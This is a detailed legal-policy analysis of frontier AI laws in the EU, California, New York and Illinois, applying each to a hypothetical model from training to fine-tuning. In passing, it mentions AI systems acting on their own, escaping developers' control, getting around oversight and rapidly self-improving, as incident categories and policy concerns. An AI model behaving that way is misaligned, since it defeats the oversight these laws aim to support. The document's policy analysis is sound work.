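The prohibition was the largest loss, but the changes to incident reporting may matter as much in practice. The June bill would have required companies to report early warnings of harm: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the escape of its weights, or a critical failure of the company's controls, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law but uses California's short list of incidents, most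 of which involve harm that has already happened.

New York kept or added several provisions that California lacks. Its 72-hour deadline starts when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California asks only for a description of its approach. A company needs the state's agreement to use an alternative schedule for summaries of its internal risk assessments, while in California it chooses the schedule and informs the state. Unlike SB 53, New York's law also exempts universities' academic research.

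The RAISE Act's main addition is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay for the office, and the department sets each developer's share. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York's law could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. The act does not let the New York office limit what models may do.

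Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, and sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes or the information changes materially. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and some former owners. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. This could help the state find out who controls a developer, but not what the developer is building.

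### Neither law forbids a model

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act forbids any model or capability. Under both laws, a company may train a model more dangerous than any before it, use it internally and sell access to it. The company must publish the required documents, follow its own framework, report certain incidents and tell the truth about the risks. Neither law requires the company to stop unless it promised to do so in its framework.

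Under New York's filing rule, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. The rule applies before release, and even to development, but a company can satisfy it by filing a form and paying its share. The act does not let the office reject a complete form because the model is dangerous. The penalty is $1,000 a day, plus whatever the company owes. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", which the act never defines.

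Critics see the lack of a safety standard as the central weakness of these laws. Jason Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation. It calls the state laws necessary steps but objects that they do not guarantee that a company's framework is adequate. ARI argues that if companies define safety for themselves, there are no standards at all. A company could comply with the law by publishing a poor framework and following it.

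In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature observes that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It argues that mandatory reports would give officials timely information and benefit public trust and accountability. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the same approach, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A detailed safety standard from 2024 might now require tests that current models pass easily and fail to test the abilities that matter most.

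It makes sense to start with disclosure, because officials who have never seen a company's internal risk assessments are badly placed to write a standard for them. The duty to follow a published framework also constrains companies somewhat. A company that drops a promise when a competitor releases something better must now publish the change and defend it. Both acts leave other law in place, so someone who suffered harm could still sue for negligence and might use the company's own documents as evidence.

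But the argument does not answer ARI's objection that a bad framework is lawful. Both legislatures come close to conceding this in their findings, where they state that they intend to create transparency and that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Neither act contains a general duty to take that care, though SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE both had roughly such a duty.

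Daniel Didech, who sponsored a similar law in the Illinois House, defended it by telling reporters that governments had neither banned cars, electricity and air travel nor left them unregulated, and had instead introduced safeguards, according to the Daily Herald. His examples better support the critics. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it, even if the manufacturer has published a safety plan and followed it.

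### Illinois becomes the third state

ARI counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, without naming them. The third, alongside California and New York, is Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as the California and New York laws and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk.

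Illinois's main innovation is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework start on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Illinois also combines New York's 72-hour deadline and ownership disclosure with whistleblower protections like California's.

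The audit only partly addresses the objection about standards. ARI distinguishes checking whether a company follows its framework from checking whether the framework is good enough. Under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage, the auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with the act and assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but would have little to object to if the company had never promised to run it.

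California has returned to some of the ideas it dropped. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent third-party assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. In September 2026, after alarm over AI systems escaping their developers' control, he also ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

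Similar bills have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because the largest developers operate in all three states and everywhere else. A company is unlikely to write separate frameworks for different states.

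### Will federal law replace the state laws?

Congress could preempt these state laws, meaning displace them with federal law on the same subject, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. An attempt in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, and that December President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation. California's governor replied the same day, in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), that the order threatened state laws protecting the public, including California's law on frontier models. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but the federal government can challenge the statute in court or put financial pressure on the state.

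Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a response to federal inaction, complaining that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal. ARI reports that by August 2026 Congress was weighing many proposals, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. ARI also reports that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. If so, the strongest US limits on releases currently come from officials' discretion, and companies can't know them in advance.

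California, New York and Illinois each let a developer meet some of its duties by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent. In California and New York, this applies to incident reporting. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

ARI's blueprint would keep the state laws and add a federal minimum, and states could still pass stricter laws. It would cover companies that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. Like the June version of RAISE, it would therefore cover a well-funded lab with no sales. A federal regulator would decide what counts as an adequate framework, and its examiners would check whether each company had one and followed it.

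The blueprint would also let senior federal officials order a company, in an emergency, to halt the development, internal use or release of a model. None of the three state laws contains this power. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials would have to use the power case by case, and it would not make any level of capability illegal in advance.

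## How would each law treat the same AI from training to resale?

The four laws use similar thresholds, but their duties begin at different times. We can compare them by applying each to one invented AI. Company A, which has $20 billion in annual revenue, uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train the model from the first section. For five months, only A's staff use it, for AI research. A then sells access and later releases the weights. Company B, with $40 million in revenue, builds a product from thousands of copies, and Company C fine-tunes the released weights.

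Suppose that A has its headquarters in California, some researchers in New York and a small office in Paris, and that everything happens in 2027, when the RAISE Act is in force. Suppose also that Newsom signed SB 1047 and that the state never changed the law's thresholds.

### Stage 1: A trains the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, A should estimate its training compute before the large run begins. The estimate will be far above 10^25, so A has two weeks to notify the Commission of the figure and explain the calculation. The Commission could therefore learn of the model before training starts.

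The duty is clear enough if A plans to sell the model, but doubtful if A plans to keep it. Recital 97 applies the model rules once a model is on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes development before then. The guidelines' passage on models still being planned or trained refers to companies that intend to put them on the market. Orrick points out that the Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines offer no significant explanation of this.

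SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required A to have its security measures, shutdown capability and safety protocol ready before training. In a part of the protocol that closely fits A's plans, A would have had to describe how its tests dealt with the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause critical harm.

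Under current California law, A is probably already a large frontier developer because of an earlier model. If this is its first frontier model, A becomes one on the first day of training, although the model does not pass 10^26 operations until day 24 of 94.

New York requires a current disclosure statement before A may develop the model there. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It covers A's model because A has researchers working on it in New York. If A developed the model entirely elsewhere, the act would not apply until someone used the model in the state.

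### Stage 2: is a model on the market if nobody can buy it?

A's researchers connect the model to their code and computing cluster and, for the next five months, have it design and run experiments for its successor. A period like this is not unusual, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025). The same source, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a detailed legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the Act's application to internal use an open question.

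A can argue that the Act's rules for models do not yet apply, because no customer has its model. Article 2 covers companies that place general-purpose models on the market. It also covers companies that put *systems* into service, which can include using them in-house, but it does not mention putting *models* into service.

The first of Pistillo's two replies is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines the term as the first supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and another EU regulation counts use in a company's own business as commercial. But Pistillo concedes that this reading would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

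The better reply has four steps:

1. A's researchers do not use bare weights. They use an agent with tools and access to a cluster, which is a system.
2. Under the Act, supplying a system "for own use in the Union" puts it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
4. A therefore owes the duties for systemic-risk models, even though no outsider has used this one.

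The third step is open to challenge because it depends on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a rule but does not let them override one. The Commission would argue that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, while A would argue that it adds something lawmakers left out of Article 2.

A's best answer is in the same recital, which says the model duties "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines accordingly list using a model for internal processes that are essential, or that affect people's rights in the EU, as a way of placing it on the market. A's answer therefore depends largely on whether its internal use counts as "essential".

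If A's engineers also come to rely on the model to maintain the software behind A's existing chatbot, A will struggle to call that work inessential. A could more easily defend using the model to make data centres more efficient, as Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve did for Google, because the chatbot would run without the improvement. Designing a successor is the hardest case. A company that sells models cannot stay in business without developing new ones, but nobody is buying the successor yet, so the research is not obviously essential for *providing* anything. On the ordinary meaning of the words, A's argument that the research is inessential is probably the stronger one.

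Using a model to train other models or automate AI research would be one of the easiest uses to keep outside the rules, even though it worries the drafters. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions models training other models among the sources of systemic risk, and the EU's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as another.

A could also try to avoid the question by cutting off its Paris office for five months, since there would then be no "own use in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so it might still apply if colleagues in California sent the agent's results to Paris. Slaughter and May (2026) warn that the boundary between intended and incidental EU use is uncertain. But this clause covers systems, not models, and a research agent has no listed high-risk purpose, so coverage under it would place almost no obligations on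 A.

### Do the EU's research exemptions help A?

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A's model does not qualify because A trained it to sell as a general-purpose model.

Even without a plan to sell, A would have to show that designing commercial models is *scientific* research. Recital 25 distinguishes this from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and efforts to develop a product or scale up its production as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training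 would be product-oriented. Most of A's work in stage 2 looks product-oriented.

The analogy with chemicals is imperfect, because research can be scientific without being laboratory scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider. Scientific research also has a broader meaning in EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. These points would help A argue that its research is scientific, but not that research was the model's sole purpose.

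Because Article 2(6) refers to systems *or* models, A could also argue that it built the agent solely for research, even though the model inside has other purposes. A could add that, if the agent is exempt, using it cannot count as putting the model on the market under Recital 97. Pistillo raises this mixed case but does not resolve it. A would still have to show that the agent's research was scientific.

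Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "regarding" a system or model before it is on the market or in service. This protects work on a model rather than work done with one, so it covers A's development of the successor. A now uses the existing model as a tool, and on Pistillo's reading the exclusion stopped covering that model when A put it to work. A might reply that its staff were testing the model by using it, but that argument would be less convincing after five months of use than after two weeks.

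The definition of a general-purpose model gives A stronger wording. Article 3(63) leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". It does not require research to be scientific or to be the sole purpose, although Recital 97 does require a sole purpose. Taken literally, the exemption describes stage 2 very well, but it applies only until the model is placed on the market, and A and the Commission disagree about when that happens. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public explanation of the Act, describes the exemption as covering work before a system or model is "released on the market", which sounds closer to A's reading than to Pistillo's.

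So A probably has few obligations under EU law during five months of pure research, though it would be unwise to use the model for anything its customers depend on. Selling the model later weakens A's position, because under the Commission's guidelines a model's lifecycle starts at the beginning of its large pre-training run, and providers are expected to assess its risks throughout. If A has signed the code of practice, it must also describe in its report to the AI Office how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Officials would then learn about stage 2 after it had ended, but they might never learn about it if A never sold the model.

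Stage 2 also makes the successor's compute harder to count. The guidelines let a developer leave out experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". When A's model runs an experiment and draws the lesson itself, that exception no longer fits, so A might have to count the experiment's compute. The addition hardly matters for a successor far above the threshold, but it could change how a smaller one is classified.

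### Stage 2 in California and New York

In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that SB 1047's prohibition on risky models mentioned commercial and public use but not private use, which left its effect on in-house models unclear. The final bill removed most of the doubt by applying its duties before any use that is "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model" or to legal compliance (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, archived by AGORA).

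A would therefore have had to test the model for critical harm and add safeguards before stage 2 began. It could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days of the first such use. The bill had no exemption for research.

It did have a gap, because the exempt purpose was training or evaluating the covered model itself. Using the model to design a successor would have triggered the duties. But if A had the model write exercises for its own further training, retrained it on them and repeated this for five months, A could say that it was still training the same model and had not begun to use it. The duties that apply before training, including the duty to protect the model and be able to shut it down, would have covered this period, but the prohibition on use would not. People who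 fear that a model could rapidly improve itself would want the prohibition to apply at that stage.

Under SB 53, internal use is not deployment, so A publishes no transparency report in stage 2. However, A's continuing duties do cover internal use. Its framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", a phrase the act does not define, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. A must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. On the default schedule, A would send one during stage 2. The word "any" suggests that a company with no assessment has nothing to send, though A would break the law if its framework promised an assessment and it skipped one.

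The summaries should cover the risk that A's model helps to build a more dangerous successor. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk that the use of "a frontier model" will contribute to an incident involving "a frontier model", and that wording doesn't require the two to be the same model.

New York's rules on internal use are nearly identical, except that A needs the state's agreement to follow a different schedule. The disclosure statement A filed before training also covers operating the model. The act's exemption for academic research does not cover companies. The clause meant to keep internal-use summaries out of public records cites the section on frameworks, apparently by mistake, instead of the section that requires the summaries, so a journalist could argue that they are not protected.

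The two state laws in force or soon to be in force are clearer than the EU Act about A's five months, but they require much less than the Act would if it applied. Under the state laws, officials receive a confidential account of the risks. Only SB 1047 would have required A to show that its safeguards were reasonable before its own researchers started work.

### Publishing an unreleased model's work

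A developer can also keep a model to itself and publish what the model produces. Suppose another company, which sells a chatbot, has an unreleased model write several hundred mathematics papers and posts them online, where anyone can use the results.

If a mathematician in Bonn builds on one of the proofs, the output has reached the EU, and Article 2(1)(c) might cover the system that wrote it. The company's main duty would then be to mark the text as machine-made. The duties for models are less likely to apply, because the exception in Recital 97 seems to fit. Proving theorems is not essential to a chatbot service and affects nobody's rights. The work would be scientific, but to use the exemption for scientific research, the company would also have to show that it had developed the model specifically for science.

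Suppose the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under SB 53, publishing the model's work does not count as deploying the model, so the company would not have to publish a transparency report, and any summary of risks from internal use would be confidential. Under SB 1047, the company would probably have had to complete its safety assessment before starting the project. It could have called the project an evaluation, since unsolved problems are a good test of a model's ability, but publishing hundreds of results as contributions to mathematics is hard to describe as *exclusively* evaluation.

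### Stage 3: A sells access

When A opens its API to European customers, it places the model on the market, so the argument about internal use no longer matters. A must then meet all the duties for systemic-risk models, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds it difficult to predict how the AI Office will use its enforcement powers.

In California and New York, selling access counts as deployment, so A must publish its transparency report by the time sales begin. Under SB 1047, A would have carried out its first assessment five months earlier. It would have had to consider the risk again before the sale, because customers may do things with the model that its own researchers would not. The bill was unclear whether A then owed the Attorney General a second statement. The 30-day deadline ran from using the model *or* making it available "for the first time", and A would have done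 these on different dates.

A might instead keep the large model inside the company and sell a smaller one distilled from it. The EU guidelines do not add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, though they count the compute used to generate private training data. The small model might then stay below 10^25. But the product could not exist without the large model, so the Commission would have a good argument that the large model was essential for providing the product and that A had therefore placed it on the market too.

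SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would not require a transparency report for a distilled model below 10^26 operations. The large model it was distilled from would remain subject to the rules on internal use. Under SB 1047, using the large model to train a different model would have required the assessment.

### Stage 4: B assembles a system

B pays for access to A's model and runs 5,000 copies of it. Each copy has a browser, a code editor and a long-term memory. The copies divide up problems and check one another's work for weeks. The system can find and exploit software flaws that the model alone cannot.

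B has done no training. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second without stopping, B generates about 7.9 trillion tokens in a year. At two operations per token for each of the model's 500 billion active parameters, that comes to about 7.9 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of what A used for training. Even if legislators counted computation at the time of use toward their existing thresholds, B's own share would not reach any of them.

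In the EU, B is the provider of a system. The Commission's guidelines distinguish modifying a model from building it into a system, and their one-third test counts only training compute, so B does not become the provider of a new model. B's duties depend on what it markets the system as, such as a general assistant or a recruitment tool, not on the system's new ability to break into computers.

B can complain to the AI Office if A breaks the rules, but B does not have to tell A about any capabilities it discovers in its own system.

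B would take on much more responsibility if A had clearly excluded the EU from its licence and B sold its product there anyway. B, with $40 million in revenue, would then have to meet systemic-risk duties for a model that cost several hundred million dollars to train.

Under SB 1047, B's product would have been a derivative of A's model, so the duties would have stayed with A. If B's copies ran on A's servers, A would have had to report safety incidents involving them and be able to shut them down. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted A's liability to someone else in return for access, so A could not have made B accept that liability in the terms of service.

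Of the four laws, only SB 1047, through its rules on computing clusters, might have led anyone to examine B because of the computing power behind its system. Suppose B ran licensed copies on rented chips. The cluster's operator would have had to identify B if B used resources "sufficient to train a covered model", even if B trained nothing. The rule would not have applied if B used fewer resources, and the operator would not have had to test what the system could do.

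SB 53 gives B no duties, because B has never trained a frontier model. A published its transparency report when it began selling access, and B's later invention does not clearly require A to publish another. If B's system caused a catastrophe, A, but not B, would have to report the incident after discovering it. Members of the public could also report it.

New York reaches the same result, although its wording is untidy. The penalty for operating a model without a disclosure statement applies to "any person", which seems to include B, but it covers only failure to file a statement the section requires, and only large frontier developers must file one. The act also preserves A's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, so A could blame B's software in court even though B had no duty under the act to examine it.

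### Stage 5: C fine-tunes the weights

A now releases the model's weights, and C fine-tunes them with 5 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $15 million. Each law measures this differently:

- **SB 1047:** the thresholds for fine-tuning are 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. C exceeds both, so it is a developer with its own covered model.
- **EU AI Act:** a third of A's training compute is about 1.33 × 10^26. C used 12.5% of A's total, so it falls well below the line.
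- **SB 53 and the RAISE Act:** a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. C used half of that.

Under SB 1047, C would have needed its own safety protocol and shutdown capability before it began fine-tuning. Most of the responsibility for the new model would have passed from A to C, though A would have had to consider this kind of fine-tuning before releasing the weights.

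C's position in the EU depends on whether it can find out how much compute A used. C can tell from the weights how many parameters the model has, but not how many tokens A trained it on. If C cannot know or estimate A's total, the much lower substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 operations applies. C used 15 times that much compute, so it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model and have to notify the Commission.

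The result is odd either way. A company that trained a new model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 operations would be at five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. C uses the same amount of compute to improve a much stronger model, yet may have no obligations as a model provider.

The guidelines suggest that if C instead fine-tuned the model through A's API, control over the weights may determine who made the change. A would keep the weights on its servers, so it might remain the only provider.

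SB 53 does not clearly make anyone responsible for C's version. A model's compute count includes the original training run, so C's version is a frontier model with 4.5 × 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer is defined by the computing power that "the person has used", and C has used too little. A court could count A's run as C's, but that would be a strained reading. C can therefore probably release its version without a transparency report, even if it has removed the model's refusals. The act does not settle whether C's version is still one of A's models, so it is unclear whether A must report an incident involving it. New York's definitions are the same.

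### A smaller company with a large model

Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses it internally for five months before selling access.

The EU would treat the start-up much like A, because the Act's test applies to the model, which is 20 times over the threshold. The maximum fine would be €15 million, since 3% of the start-up's turnover is far less than that. SB 1047 would also have covered the start-up, because at the speed used earlier the run takes about 112 million H100 chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million at any price above 89 cents an hour.

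In California and New York, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It does not have to adopt a framework, send summaries of internal risks or, in New York, file a disclosure statement. It can spend five months using its model to design a stronger one without telling either state, unless a critical safety incident occurs. It must publish a basic transparency report when it starts selling access, but neither act sets a fine for failing to do so.

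New York's original bill, which used a spending test, could have covered the start-up fully. Even under the revenue test, the start-up could become a large developer without increasing its own sales if A bought control of it, because A's revenue would count towards the total.

The table gives the likelier reading where the wording is unclear.

| Stage | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) |
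|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A trains the model | Notify the Commission, at least if A plans to sell | Security, shutdown capability and protocol before training | Company-wide duties apply, including the framework | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement |
| 2. A uses it internally | Probably little for pure research; full model duties if the use is essential to a product | Assessment first; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments | As SB 53, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
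| 3. A sells access | Full systemic-risk duties | Risk considered again; no sale if the risk is unreasonable | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| 4. B assembles a system | B's duties depend on the system's purpose; A keeps the model duties | None for B; A answers for the derivative | None for B | None for B |
| 5. C fine-tunes the weights | C is not a model provider if it can learn or estimate A's compute; otherwise it probably is | C is a developer with full duties | Probably none for C | Probably none for C |
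| Variant: start-up with $100 million in revenue | Same as A | Same as A | Basic report at release and incident reports; no fine | As SB 53; no disclosure statement |

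## Is the model, the system or the company the better thing to regulate?

Each of the four laws leaves a gap in this example. California and New York require little of a start-up that trains a huge model, because its revenue is low, and none of the four laws would make Company B test what its 5,000 agents can do to other people's computers. A legislature could close some of these gaps by changing what it regulates, though it would probably create others. The company, the model and the system each have serious defenders as the thing to regulate, and lawmakers usually judge a system by its use.

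### The case for the company

The fullest argument for regulating companies is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that Dean Ball co-wrote before joining the White House's science office. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover developers based on characteristics such as their research budgets, and to deal mostly with how the whole company behaves. They leave narrow tools such as facial recognition to other rules.

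They first argue that compute thresholds are becoming a worse measure, though they accept that the law often relies on rough ones. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It beat other leading models at mathematics and coding, and did better still when it ran longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many leading models in those subjects, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

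Compute is also becoming harder to count. A law would have to specify whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, and whether all use of a model is training if the model keeps learning from its users. It would also have to specify whether to cover a small model because a large model discovered the more efficient design it uses. Lawmakers could answer each question, but different states might answer differently, and developers would prefer whichever method kept them below the threshold.

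A law could instead name the dangerous abilities themselves. But experts disagree about what those abilities are and how to measure them, and some may emerge during training, when testing is hardest. Such a law could also discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, if finding one is what brings them under regulation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger lies in how a developer runs its business. A spy might steal a training method rather than a model. A badly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a highly capable agent that knows no dangerous biology is combined with a weaker model that knows some. Rules about individual models would miss most of these risks.

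They compare AI developers to banks, which US regulators supervise largely as institutions. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank's product, because people keep finding new ways to trick it and its developer has to keep monitoring it.

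A law that regulates the company also doesn't have to define a "new" model. Under SB 53, it is unclear whether a developer that adds powerful tools to a model must publish another transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or using. It would also report big decisions in between, whether or not the result counts as a new model.

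Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could change the figure or count only spending on compute. It could also use a hybrid, which would cover a whole company if it trained one model with 10^26 operations or at a compute cost of $100 million. They think the hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 is such a hybrid, with a revenue test added.

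Spending is a better test than revenue for the laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no sales, because the law would cover it as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year. The start-up with $100 million in revenue might still not be covered. Its training run costs about $225 million at $2 an hour for an H100 chip, so its whole research budget could stay well below $1 billion.

The spending test also has a problem of definition. Only research aimed at models with broad abilities comparable to or beyond "typical human cognition" counts, so a large technology company would have to decide how much of its work on search or advertising qualifies. This matters less than the disputes about compute, because the biggest developers would be far over $1 billion however they counted their spending.

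Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a developer could split its research budget among several companies. But courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier the split would be obvious. Dangerous abilities may also spread to companies far behind the frontier, a harder problem to which Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

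Company B shows another weakness of a company test. One of their main objections to model thresholds is that scaffolding and extra computation can make a system far more capable than the model inside it. This objection supports a company test when the large developer builds the scaffolding itself. But when a firm with $40 million in revenue builds it, a test aimed at large developers misses the added capability, just as a compute threshold does.

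Their criticism of thresholds is also partly out of date. By "training compute" they mean computation before reinforcement learning begins, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU guidelines count reinforcement learning too. Their objection about computation at the time of use still applies.

### The case for the model

Defenders of model-based rules argue that these rules can apply early, because a developer can estimate compute before training. A rule applied then addresses an ability once, at its source, before thousands of companies build on the model. Heim and Koessler accept that other measures track risk more closely, including capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms. They still prefer raw compute as a first filter because the alternatives are harder to measure and some are available too late.

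In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield draws an analogy with electricity. Governments regulate the electricity supply itself as well as the appliances that use it, because an unsafe supply would make everything built on it unsafe. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them in the country. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's compute, data, test results and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard.

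Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and they would face a penalty for using an unregistered one. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could quickly halt the model's commercial use by suspending its registration. Company B would have to check that A's model was registered, but it would not have to disclose what its own system could do.

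Hadfield and her colleagues suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it to mark the limit of what the government knew, and did not claim that danger began there. Their reasoning is a good answer to the complaint that nobody has shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially dangerous. Officials need that evidence if the threshold decides what a company may build, but not if it only decides whom they should question.

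The most serious challenge comes from changes in how developers improve AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that rules based on compute depended on a period when bigger pre-training runs produced most of the progress. Regulators could then see who was making the runs, roughly predict the results, and concentrate on a few rich companies. If progress came from elsewhere, many more companies might reach the level that pre-training alone can provide and then compete to get past it by less predictable means. Caputo also thinks the EU Act's use of the word "model" is becoming a problem as systems and agents become important sources of risk.

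Part of this has happened. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that post-training usually added about 1% to a model's pre-training compute, and that the largest ordinary case they knew of was about 14%. According to industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan, post-training took 10% to 20% of the total by mid-2025. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

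Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, such as coding. A training-compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. In a rough illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

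But developers kept pursuing larger training runs. Even in 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once companies had used up the easy gains from post-training. In 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quoted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos with about 10^27 operations. A calculation published with *My picture of the present in AI* reaches about 1.3 × 10^27 by assuming that a company ran 300 megawatts of chips for three months. These are outsiders' estimates, but if they are roughly right, the newest leading models used about ten times California's threshold, and the limit on scaling that Caputo thought might be near has not stopped larger runs.

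Training compute therefore still identifies the leading models reasonably well, but it is a much weaker guide to what people can do with them. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* found that, for OpenAI's reasoning models, matching the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that most future gains from this method will have to come from longer and more expensive runs at the time of use. Training thresholds do not count that computation.

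*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes from similar evidence that compute thresholds are useful for finding models that deserve attention but cannot govern what happens after training. The EU already uses compute roughly this way, to identify models that need the closer testing set out in its code of practice.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the EU threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to do so.

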